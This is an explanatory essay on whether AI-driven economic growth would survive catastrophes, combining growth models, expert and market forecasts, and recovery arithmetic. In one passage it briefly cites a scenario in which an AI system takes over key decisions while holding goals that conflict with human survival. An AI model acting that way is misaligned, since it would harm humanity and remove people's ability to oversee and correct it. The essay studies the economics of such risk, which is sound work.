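# Whether AI-Driven Growth Would Survive Catastrophic Setbacks

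## What would it mean for AI-driven growth to survive a catastrophe?

Economic growth is the rise in what an economy produces, usually measured per person. In the United States it has averaged roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Many economists think that artificial intelligence (AI) will raise that rate, and some think it will raise it a great deal. AI could also cause disasters, from an attack on the banks to human extinction, and an economy that runs on AI would still face earthquakes, wars and epidemics like any other. Whether the extra growth would survive such an event depends partly on how economies recover. It also depends on what "survive" means, because an economy can return to fast growth and still have permanently lost much of what it gained from AI.

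### How AI could raise growth

Economists usually treat output as coming from two inputs, labour and capital. Labour is the work people do. Capital is anything people have built that goes on helping to produce, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts intellectual property as capital along with equipment and buildings. AI models are therefore capital, as are the chips that run them. Output can grow because an economy uses more of these inputs, or because better technology or organisation gets more out of the same inputs. Total factor productivity, which is output divided by labour and capital combined, measures the second kind of growth. In 2025, the output of US private business rose by 2.6% and its combined inputs by 1.7%, leaving 0.8% for total factor productivity (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026; figures are rounded).

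As long as machines need people, adding capital alone can produce only limited growth. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) describes the standard case, in which labour and capital are poor substitutes. Each additional machine then adds less to output, and output per person stops growing unless technology keeps making workers more effective. AI might loosen that limit in two ways.

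One way AI could drive growth is by automating production. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, define automation as switching a task from labour to capital. In their account, the gain comes after the switch, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the US sectors they studied. The switch itself brings no gain, because a firm makes it when machine and worker cost the same. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have missed 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because they call their numbers preliminary and used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated each year.

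The other way is to automate research. A new idea can raise productivity everywhere at once, and ideas about chips, robots and algorithms make the next round of automation cheaper. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the view of machines taking over tasks one by one, which may make AI's potential look limited, no longer holds once machines also do research.

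The effect of all this on the growth rate is unsettled. Trammell and Korinek find models in which AI lowers the growth rate, raises it permanently, makes it rise indefinitely, or produces infinite output in finite time, the last of which is physically impossible. US growth stayed near 2% while electric light, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, raises the possibility that such inventions only kept growth at that rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still thinks an acceleration is "distinctly possible", though he expects it to be delayed by weak links, which are tasks that other tasks cannot easily replace, so that slowness or failure in one holds up everything else.

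### Growth rates and levels

A growth acceleration is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate, and small differences in that rate compound. Output per person doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year, 14 years at 5%, and a little over 7 years at 10%. After 30 years, it reaches 1.8 times its starting level at 2%, 4.3 times at 5%, and more than 17 times at 10%.

The level of output is how much the economy produces in a given year, and the growth rate is a poor guide to it after a disaster. An economy that shrinks from 100 to 70 and then grows by 10% is still only at 77. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, also counts repair work as production. A naive reader of growth rates may therefore conclude that natural disasters are good for the economy, a mistake that *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) warns against.

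### What a disaster can leave behind

The mildest outcome is a level loss, a one-time fall in output after which growth continues at its old rate. Suppose criminals use an AI system that outperforms every human at software engineering to hack the financial system, a misuse that Jones worries about. Banks close, firms cannot borrow, and output falls by a tenth. Then the banks repair their systems and the economy grows as fast as before, but from a lower level. Ordinary recessions seem to follow this pattern. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, found that growth returns to its long-run rate without the period of faster growth needed to bring output back to its earlier trend.

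A permanent loss of output costs far more than one bad year. *The Financial Crisis at 10* (Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein 2018), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimates that the 2007–08 crisis persistently lowered US output by roughly 7%, a loss worth about $70,000 to every American. That sum depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. GDP per person was about $50,000 in 2007, so a 7% loss is $3,500 a year. If that loss lasts forever, it is worth $70,000 today at a discount rate of 5%, or $175,000 at 2%.

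A growth loss is a lasting fall in the growth rate, and it can happen without any destruction. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe future in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. If the winners then used their position to keep out new firms and new ideas, growth could settle at a lower rate for as long as they kept that position. If growth in an AI economy dropped from 5% to 3%, few people would call it a catastrophe in the first year. But after 20 years the economy would be about a third smaller than it would otherwise have been, and after 40 years it would be less than half the size.

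Lasting damage is harm that continues every year because nobody can withdraw its source. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, imagines someone using a chatbot to design a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and takes three months to cause symptoms. He remarks that nuclear weapons are manageable only because they are so rare. If a model able to design such viruses were free to download, catching the first attacker would help little, because thousands of computers would hold copies. Every year would bring new outbreaks, along with the cost of vaccines, screening and closed borders. The economy might still grow, but unlike the damage to a ruined city, these yearly losses would not shrink as people rebuilt.

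A related difficulty is irreversibility, which means that people cannot go back to an older technology once a newer one is in use. Jones and Tonetti assume something close to this in their model, where people never resume a task once machines have taken it over. That seems reasonable for the decades of growth they measure. After a disaster, however, how long the harm lasts might depend on whether people could resume such tasks.

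Extinction ends the series altogether. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, puts the difference in a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the benefit people get from it, ρ is the discount rate, and E is the average over possible futures. S_t is a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers c_t for a while, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, and how fast the economy was growing no longer matters.

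Growiec and Prettner describe a scenario in which an AI system outperforms people at every economically valuable task, takes over the main decisions, and has goals that conflict with human survival. People might die out at once, or much later, when the system acquires some new capability. They also count an outcome as existential if survivors remain locked in a drastically worse state, and Leigh likewise groups collapse with no possible recovery together with extinction.

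The hazard rate of such an event is the chance that it happens in a given year, if it has not happened already. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate the Australian Treasury lecture cites, puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6. That is a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year if the risk is the same every year. Hazards compound as growth does, so a hazard rate of 1% a year leaves a 74% chance of avoiding the event for 30 years and a 37% chance of avoiding it for a century.

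### Three meanings of "robust"

Calling AI-driven growth robust may mean only that output would return to its old peak after a disaster. A stronger claim is that output would return to the path it would have followed without the disaster. It may also mean that people would still end up better off than if nobody had adopted AI.

A small example shows how these differ. An economy that would have grown by 2% a year without AI adopts it and grows by 5%. After ten years, AI causes a disaster that cuts output by 30%, and then growth resumes at 5%.

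| Year | With AI, no disaster | With AI and the disaster | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 (just after the disaster) | 163 | 114 | 122 |
| 13 | 189 | 132 | 129 |
| 18 | 241 | 168 | 143 |
| 30 | 432 | 303 | 181 |

By year 18 output has passed its old peak of 163, so growth is robust in the weakest sense. But output is still 30% below its old path in year 30, and it would stay 30% below indefinitely if nothing else changed. Even so, by year 13 the economy has overtaken the one without AI, and it stays ahead from then on.

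After 2008, growth in the United States survived in one of the first two senses but not the other. By 2017 output was above its pre-crisis peak but still about 12 percentage points below the pre-crisis trend. Barnichon and colleagues attribute roughly 7 of those points to the crisis. Economists have not agreed that this is the normal pattern. *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) lists four rival hypotheses about output after natural disasters. Under "creative destruction", demand for rebuilding or an inflow of aid makes the economy grow faster than before. Under "build back better", growth suffers at first, but output ends up higher because modern equipment replaces outdated equipment. Under "recovery to trend", capital and workers flow in until output returns to its earlier path. Output stays below that path permanently only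 under "no recovery", and even then it may keep growing.

Comparing an economy with and without AI is harder than the table makes it look. The ten good years before the disaster also count, and their weight depends on the discount rate. Output is also only a rough measure of well-being. A disaster that kills many people may hardly lower output per survivor, and GDP mostly misses the benefit of any help AI gave in curing diseases before the disaster. The AI economy can also fall behind slowly, without a crash. If its growth in the example had instead dropped to 1% in year 10, it would have stayed ahead for about 29 more years and then fallen behind for good.

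### Disasters that AI causes and disasters that merely strike

The last column of the table leaves out the disaster because AI caused it, so an economy without AI would have avoided it. An earthquake, by contrast, would have hit both economies. If it had reduced each one's output by 30%, the economy without AI would have fallen from 122 to 85, and the AI economy, at 114, would have been well ahead even in the worst year.

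That conclusion assumes that the earthquake damages both economies equally, but an economy that runs on AI may have more that can break. In slides with the same title as his essay, Jones (2026) gives as examples of weak links the supply chains that failed during Covid-19 and the ASML machines that chip makers use. If the earthquake hit a link that only the AI economy relied on, and the other economy lost 5% instead of 30%, the AI economy would stand at 114 and the other at 116. Slower adoption of AI might then reduce the damage, but it wouldn't change the chance of an earthquake.

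Slowing AI can avoid, or at least postpone, only the disasters that AI causes, such as AI-enabled bank hacks, a virus designed with a downloaded AI model, or an AI takeover. AI can also add to risks that already exist. Terrorists tried to use biological agents long before there were chatbots, and the Australian Treasury lecture counts 33 such attacks between 1970 and 2019, with 9 deaths. AI could make the next attempt more likely to succeed by spreading specialist knowledge. If the hazard of a catastrophic attack were 0.1% a year without AI and 0.3% with it, holding AI back would avoid the additional 0.2 percentage points but leave the original 0.1%. Some growth also funds protection against other hazards, so holding AI back could leave those hazards higher than necessary.

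This raises three questions. Can disasters undo the gains from faster growth, and in which of the senses above? Do the economists who forecast those gains account for disasters? And does the case for slowing AI depend on the answers? It may depend on them less than one would think. Someone could want to slow AI for fear of extinction even if they expect the economy to recover from every crash. Someone else could expect repeated crashes and still oppose slowing AI, if slowing it wouldn't prevent them.

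## How much acceleration is forecast, and do the forecasts allow for disasters?

Forecasts of US economic growth around 2030 range from about 2.4% to more than 20% a year. The models behind the fastest forecasts include no wars, financial crashes, epidemics or AI takeovers, so they can't be used to predict how growth would fare after such an event. Surveys and market prices may reflect the risk of disaster, since forecasters and bond buyers may have one in mind, but it is hard to isolate its effect on their forecasts or on prices.

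### What experts expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 people with a record of unusually accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. When the respondents gave forecasts based on whatever AI progress they themselves expected, the median in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run, so this is an acceleration, but a small one. (It is also growth of the whole economy. Growth per person would be lower if the population grew.)

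The respondents expected AI to keep improving. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year up to 2050, and the experts taken together expected around 4%. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5%. The United States last achieved 3.5% growth over a ten-year period in 1992–2001.

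Forecasters disagree mostly about how very capable AI would affect an economy. Only 5.2% of the variance in their forecasts comes from disagreement about AI capabilities, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a blog post that quotes a summary of the results.

The economists' written reasons for their forecasts include disasters, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey. Some economists expected global conflicts, trade wars, climate change and political instability to offset part of the boost from AI. Others raised existential risk from AI, the collapse of society and war, especially if AI progressed rapidly. A few economists with the highest growth forecasts thought that US GDP might stop being a meaningful number, for instance because the United States might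 no longer exist.

The forecasts therefore allow for disasters, at least where the forecasters thought of them, but the summary has no figure for how much anyone lowered their forecast as a result. The best clue is the economists' 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario, which runs from 1% to 7% a year. If the economy grew by 3.5% a year until 2050 and a disaster then halved it, average growth over the whole period would be little more than 0.5% a year, which is below the bottom of that range. The economists may still have thought such a disaster possible, since an 80% range leaves a 20% chance of growth outside it.

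### Why one growth rate can hide a collapse

A median forecast barely reflects a small chance of disaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks the economy has a 90% chance of growing by 4% next year and a 10% chance of halving. The median forecast is 4%, and it would be 4% even if the bad outcome were human extinction. The mean is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × (−50%), or −1.4%. Likewise, if 90 out of 100 forecasters predict 4% growth and the other ten predict a collapse, the group's median forecast is 4%.

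A survey's mean forecast would reflect the risk of disaster much more clearly for next year than for 2050. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the economy grows by 4% a year for 25 years, reaching 2.67 times its present size, and a 10% chance that it ends up at half its present size. The mean outcome is an economy 2.45 times its present size, which is what steady growth of about 3.6% a year would produce. A one-in-ten chance of a collapse deeper than the Great Depression therefore lowers the implied growth rate by only 0.4 percentage points. If the 10% were a chance of extinction, with output of zero, the implied rate would still be about 3.6%.

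A long-run growth forecast is therefore a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe, even if the forecaster has thought carefully about that risk. It would be more useful to ask forecasters directly how likely the economy is to be smaller in 2050 than it is now.

### Growth slowed by weak links

Growth models at least make their assumptions visible, and one assumption does much to explain why economists expect so little from very capable AI. It concerns the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave total output finite. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, while everything else stayed the same. Jones and Tonetti show that output would be multiplied by

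(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. If cognitive work's share is one third, which is a rough guess, even an unlimited supply of it would raise output by only about 19%. The gain happens only once, because the other two thirds then limit output.

Larger gains require automating more and more tasks, and Jones and Tonetti simulate that process for two futures. In one, machines keep improving at their past pace in American private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in output per person then rises gradually from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 incomes are 13% higher than without the acceleration. The 13% estimate is not firm, since Jones and Tonetti put it at 19% in an earlier version of the paper, from January 2026.

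In the other future, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth reaching 13% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate. It is better read as an upper extreme than as a forecast, and Jones and Tonetti expect a mixture of the two futures.

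Nothing in either simulation can destroy output. Ideas accumulate and never disappear, capital wears out at a steady 5% a year, and the population grows by 1% a year. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth still eventually drops to roughly the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower future, this slowdown does not become visible for about 75 years.

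The two economists do discuss catastrophe, but outside the model. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk, Balsinde (2026) reports their suggestion that the long delay may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. However, Jones has also argued that weak links may speed up the risks even as they slow the benefits, since damage to a single link can do great harm. In that case, the disasters could come decades before most of the growth.

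Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written in reply, disputes the delay and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that if general-purpose robots can do ordinary physical work about as well as people by around 2030, the remaining weak links will be things like energy supply, and the slow improvement of human workers will no longer hold growth back. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces the divide largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. The historical data show how slowly single-purpose machines took over the last tasks, so they cannot settle the dispute over whether machines that can learn any job would follow the same pattern.

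### Scenarios with much faster growth

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, which sets out scenarios in which growth could reach 15% within a few years. The scenarios start from three quantities: the share of tasks that AI can do, the share of those tasks for which people use it, and the productivity gain on each. Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it for 10% of those, or about 1.4% of all tasks. The scenarios differ mainly in how far these numbers rise by 2030.

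| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and do not call them predictions. The extreme scenario requires the share of tasks done with AI to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. The researchers also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, fed the answers into the model, and got median growth of 5.3% in 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.5%, less than half as much. Either people don't see what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or the model overstates how much AI progress raises growth.

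Korinek and colleagues are franker about disasters than the other modellers. They write that they leave out catastrophic risks, business cycles, politics and financial disruptions, and that any of these could matter in any scenario. Their model also leaves out a more ordinary danger, which is that people who lose their jobs spend less, and this can put others out of work. That may not matter much in the modest scenario, where unemployment barely changes. But in the extreme scenario, unemployment is higher than at its peak after the 2008 crisis, and growth of 15% depends on people continuing to buy what the economy produces.

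Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has built a model called GATE that produces still faster growth. Its central idea is that an economy can accumulate AI workers much faster than human ones, by making more chips, better chips and better algorithms. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of economically useful tasks. With the default settings, growth is 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

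Potlogea and Ho tried to lower the model's growth forecasts by adding three possibilities: AI developers could fail to capture all the value of their research, investors could be unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers could be unable to move to other tasks. With all three included, growth was still 12% by the time AI could do 40% of tasks and exceeded 30% around full automation. None of the three is a disaster. The closest Potlogea and Ho come to discussing one is their remark that the case for investing more in AI has to be weighed against the harm that AI development may do to others.

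One good reason to doubt GATE's growth rates is that the model puts the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the gap but cannot tell which is right. Investors may be investing far too little, or they may know of obstacles that the model leaves out. Disasters could be among those obstacles, though nobody has shown that they are.

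Part of the difference between these models comes from σ. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, and GATE's default setting corresponds to about 0.6. With those values in the formula above, and again with infinite productivity in a third of the economy, output rises by 50% and 87% respectively, instead of 19%. There is little evidence for any particular value. Korinek and colleagues note that some published estimates are above 1, where no task is essential.

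In 2023, before they helped build GATE, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, usually taken to mean growth above 30% a year. Their main argument for it was that doubling every input to an economy may more than double its output, because a larger workforce also produces more ideas. A society could keep doubling an AI workforce, which it can't do at will with a human one. They treated the difficulty of making AI do what people want as one of several objections, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Potlogea and Ho write that GATE's results have moved them towards expecting explosive growth in more situations, though they still think anyone nearly certain that it will happen, or that it is impossible, is probably overconfident.

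The growth figures for 2025 do not show an acceleration. GDP grew 2.4%, according to Marginal Revolution, and total factor productivity in private business rose 0.8%, less than the 1% a year that Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI. But this is weak evidence against the faster scenarios, which hardly differ from the modest one until after 2027.

### Interest rates and share prices

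Investors make forecasts too, and they lose money when they are wrong. The most useful price for this purpose is the long-term real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have argued that it should rise if people expect AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer more. Roughly,

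r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the discount rate, γ is risk aversion, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and h is the yearly hazard rate of extinction. If γ is 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% adds 6 percentage points to the interest rate. A hazard rate of 1% a year adds 1 point. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that investors expect neither rapid growth nor extinction. High rates could reflect either expectation, because investors would demand a higher return in both cases.

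The risk of a disaster that people survive has the opposite effect if the bond still pays, because savings are most valuable when everyone is poor. With γ at 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, so a 1% yearly chance of such a fall would lower the interest rate by about 3 percentage points. Fear of a collapse could therefore cancel out the effect of expected growth and leave the interest rate looking normal.

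The best evidence on what investors do comes from Andrews and Farboodi (2025, updated July 2026). *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth or of a greater risk of extinction. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

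The simplest model implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, where "extreme" covers both extinction and an abundance so great that money no longer matters. It would be odd if good news about AI progress made people expect less growth, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. The gains may go to people who own shares, leaving the typical bond buyer worse off. Rich people who gain from AI may save more and bid up the price of safe assets. Or AI may improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. Greater fear of a survivable disaster would also fit the direction of the change, although changes in uncertainty about consumption play little part in their simple model.

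The pattern also depends on whether the model is open or closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell after releases of closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. The rise could mean that investors expect open models to spread growth more widely, that they consider them more dangerous, or both. I doubt anyone should infer a probability of disaster from these movements, but they do suggest that investors take large effects from AI seriously.

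Share prices are even harder to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) treats AI shares partly as insurance. In its model, a sudden leap in AI has a small chance of happening each year. The leap would raise total consumption by half but cut the typical investor's consumption by a quarter, because the gains would go to the owners of private AI companies. AI shares do well when this happens, so investors pay extra for them. If the yearly chance is 1%, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. A high price could therefore mean that investors are afraid of AI-driven growth. It could also be a mistake, which would point to a coming crash.

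The risk of extinction shrinks this premium, since insurance is worthless if nobody is left to collect. If one in five of these leaps killed everyone, AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as others instead of twice as much. The example deserves some caution because AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, apart from a preface and an appendix. Chen also reports that one of its propositions, about the decision to block AI development, fails when extinction risk is included, though this does not affect the price comparison. Andrews and Farboodi reach a related result with a more general argument. When two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives, so changes in that ratio don't directly reveal the chance of extinction.

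## How large or frequent would disasters have to be to cancel the gains?

A disaster that wiped out 30% of output would cancel about four and a half years of the extra growth if AI had raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, but 71 years of it if AI had raised growth only to 2.5%. The more AI speeds up growth, the less a given loss matters, provided that faster growth does not make disasters more likely or more damaging. Some of the lost output may also come back. How much depends on what drives growth, and the kind of automation that could speed up growth the most could also make recovery slower or incomplete.

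### A single disaster

Suppose AI adds Δ to the yearly growth rate, and a disaster destroys a share d of output without changing growth. After t years the extra growth has multiplied output by e^(Δt), and the disaster has multiplied it by 1 − d. The two cancel out when

t = ln(1 / (1 − d)) / Δ

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives t in years, compared with an economy without AI that grows by 2%.

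| Share of output lost | Growth of 10% | Growth of 3.5% | Growth of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.5 | 24 | 71 |
| 50% | 9 | 46 | 139 |
| 90% | 29 | 154 | 461 |

The last column matches the median forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues, and the middle column matches the median forecast of their economists if AI progresses very rapidly. Growth of 10% is close to Jones and Tonetti's simulated rate for 2040 if machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have.

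The t years begin when growth speeds up, not when the disaster happens. An economy that has already grown 10% a year for five years can lose 30% of its output and still be ahead of the one without AI. If it grows 2.5% a year instead, it is only 16% ahead after thirty years, and the same loss leaves it 19% behind.

Timing matters even more if the disaster also ends the acceleration, because the AI economy then makes no further gains. It stays ahead only if the disaster comes after at least t years of faster growth. A 50% loss would have to come at least nine years in with growth of 10%, or at least 46 years in with growth of 3.5%.

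### Repeated disasters

Now suppose such disasters strike at random with hazard rate h. If growth between disasters is g, average growth over a long period is

g − h × ln(1 / (1 − d))

Disasters cancel the acceleration when the second term equals Δ, which happens when the average gap between disasters equals t. The table therefore also shows how often disasters would have to occur to cancel each acceleration. A 30% loss every four and a half years (a hazard rate of 22% a year) or a 90% loss every 29 years (3.5% a year) would be enough to cancel a rise in growth from 2% to 10%. For a rise to 3.5%, a 30% loss every 24 years (4.2% a year) or a 90% loss every 154 years (0.65% a year) would be enough. At a hazard rate of 0.65% a year, the chance of at least one such disaster in a century is 48%. This calculation should include only the disasters that AI adds, because the others would slow both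 economies.

Outcomes can differ widely from the long-run average. Suppose 90% losses are just frequent enough to cancel the gains from 10% growth. Over 30 years, the economy has a 35% chance of avoiding disaster and growing to 20 times its starting size. It has a 37% chance of suffering exactly one disaster and ending at twice its starting size, about level with the economy without AI. In the remaining 28% of cases, it suffers two or more and ends at a fifth of its starting size or less. Output is so large in the disaster-free cases that mean output grows by 6.9% a year, even though the typical long-run growth rate is 2%. Someone who looked only at the mean would think that most of the acceleration had survived.

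The formula also assumes that people ignore the danger. Akao and Sakamoto (2018), in *A theory of disasters and long-run growth*, find that disasters may lower average growth, but that a higher risk of them can still accompany better long-run performance. This could happen, for example, if people who fear a disaster save more, and the economy then builds more capital between disasters.

### How much of the loss comes back

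The arithmetic so far treats the lost output as gone for good. In the Solow model, the standard textbook model of growth, it comes back. Hallegatte and Hourcade (2006), in *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, set out its core equations: labour, capital and technology produce output, people save a fixed share of it, the savings become new capital, and old capital wears out. If a disaster destroys half the capital but spares the workers, each remaining machine has twice as many people to use it. Output falls by less than half, so savings are large relative to the capital that is left, and capital grows faster than usual until the old ratio returns. From these equations one can work out the share of the gap that closes each year, which is roughly

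(1 − capital's share of income) × (population growth + technology growth + depreciation)

Suppose population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% and capital depreciates by 5%, so the second bracket adds up to 8%. Capital's share has historically been about one third in rich countries, according to Trammell and Korinek. With these values, losing half the capital lowers output by 21%, and half of that gap closes in about 13 years.

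AI could raise capital's share of income. Trammell and Korinek describe how, if machines can substitute well enough for workers, accumulating capital alone can sustain growth, and capital's share rises towards 1. If the share were 0.9, losing half the capital would lower output by 46%, and closing half the gap would take about 87 years. That estimate uses an approximation that works best for small losses. Solving the equations exactly gives 105 years, compared with 12 years at a capital share of one third. A Solow economy recovers because its workers and knowledge survive and need new machines to work with. If machines did most of the work, a disaster that destroyed them would also remove most of the workforce needed for recovery.

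Recovery would speed up again in an AI economy because technology would improve faster and capital would wear out sooner. If technology improved by 10% a year instead of 2%, the second bracket would double and the 87 years would shrink to 43. If technology growth stayed at 2% but machines wore out at 20% a year, half the gap would close in about 30 years, because the economy would already be replacing much of its capital every year.

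In the limiting case, capital alone produces output. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = AK, in which A is the output from each unit of capital. Leaving depreciation aside, growth equals A times the share of output that people save, so an economy with A at 0.4 and a saving rate of 25% grows by 10% a year. If a disaster destroys half its capital, output and savings both halve, but growth is still 10%. The economy passes its old peak after seven years, but at the same saving rate it stays 50% below its old path forever. To close the gap in 20 years, people would have to save about 34% of output, starting when their income had just halved.

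An economy may come close to this case even if its tasks are poor substitutes for one another. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data make machines steadily more productive, and machines eventually replace people within each task. Once capital can also accumulate, the economy behaves approximately like an AK economy with a rising A, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

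Growth of that kind feeds on itself. The argument that doubling every input more than doubles output, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, leads to the same pattern. A simple equation for it is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

with a and b above zero. The growth rate is aY^b, so it rises with the size of the economy. Solving the equation shows that Y^(−b) falls by ab every year. When it reaches zero, output is infinite, and that happens after

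1 / (b × current growth rate)

years. Output cannot really become infinite, so the date only marks a point by which something must have broken the pattern. With b at 0.55, an estimate from historical data discussed below, and current growth of 10%, the date is 18 years away. If a disaster halves output, growth drops to 6.8% and the date moves to 27 years away.

The economy takes about 8.4 years to regain its pre-disaster size. Because growth depends only on size, it then follows the path it would have taken without the disaster, 8.4 years late. The gap in output widens in the meantime because the undamaged economy is accelerating. Ten years after the disaster, output is 72% below what it would have been.

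| Model | Fall in output when half the capital is lost | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Solow, capital's share one third | 21% | Half the gap closes in about 13 years |
| Solow, capital's share 0.9 | 46% | Half the gap closes in about 87 years |
| AK | 50% | The gap stays at 50% |
| Self-accelerating | 50% | The gap widens |

The last row assumes the disaster halves everything that drives growth. If it destroyed machines but left knowledge intact, growth would slow less. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, output is technology times capital, so each surviving machine would produce as much as before, and the capital stock would at first grow at the same rate. But technology would advance more slowly, because a smaller economy has less to spend on research.

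All of these models assume that people can start rebuilding immediately and that everyone who wants a job has one. Hallegatte and Hourcade built a version of the Solow model in which prices, wages and hiring adjust slowly, and compared it with the standard model after a sudden 10% fall in productivity. Both reached the same long-run state, but the slump was deeper in their version, where employment was about 3% below normal two years after the shock and took ten years to recover. They also found that, for a given capacity to fund reconstruction, losses stayed moderate as long as disasters were small and rare enough, and rose sharply beyond that threshold.

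The reason is clearest in a later version of the model, in which the economy can spend at most about 1% of GDP a year on reconstruction. Hallegatte and Dumas (2009), in *Can natural disasters have positive consequences?*, consider this limit necessary to reproduce how slowly places have recovered from past disasters. Under this limit, repairing damage worth 2.5% of GDP takes at least two and a half years. If disasters destroy capital faster than people can rebuild it, the damage accumulates, and the economy may fall into a poverty trap. A country that had lost half its capital would surely spend more than 1% of GDP on rebuilding, so the exact limit may not apply to a catastrophe, but some limit would.

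Hallegatte and Dumas mainly tested whether economies can "build back better". Even if people rebuilt with the latest equipment, output ended up only very slightly higher than without the disaster. If people replaced lost equipment with the same kind, the losses were larger than if technology had advanced at its usual pace. Disasters did not change the long-run growth rate in either case, because it depended only on how fast the best available technology improved.

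### Ten thousand years of shocks

History contains both accelerating growth and many disasters, so it offers a rough test of whether the two are compatible. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a self-accelerating equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The equation has the same form as the one above, plus a term for depreciation and a random term that pushes output up or down at every moment. Roodman calls the falls "statistical Black Deaths". Estimated output rises from $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

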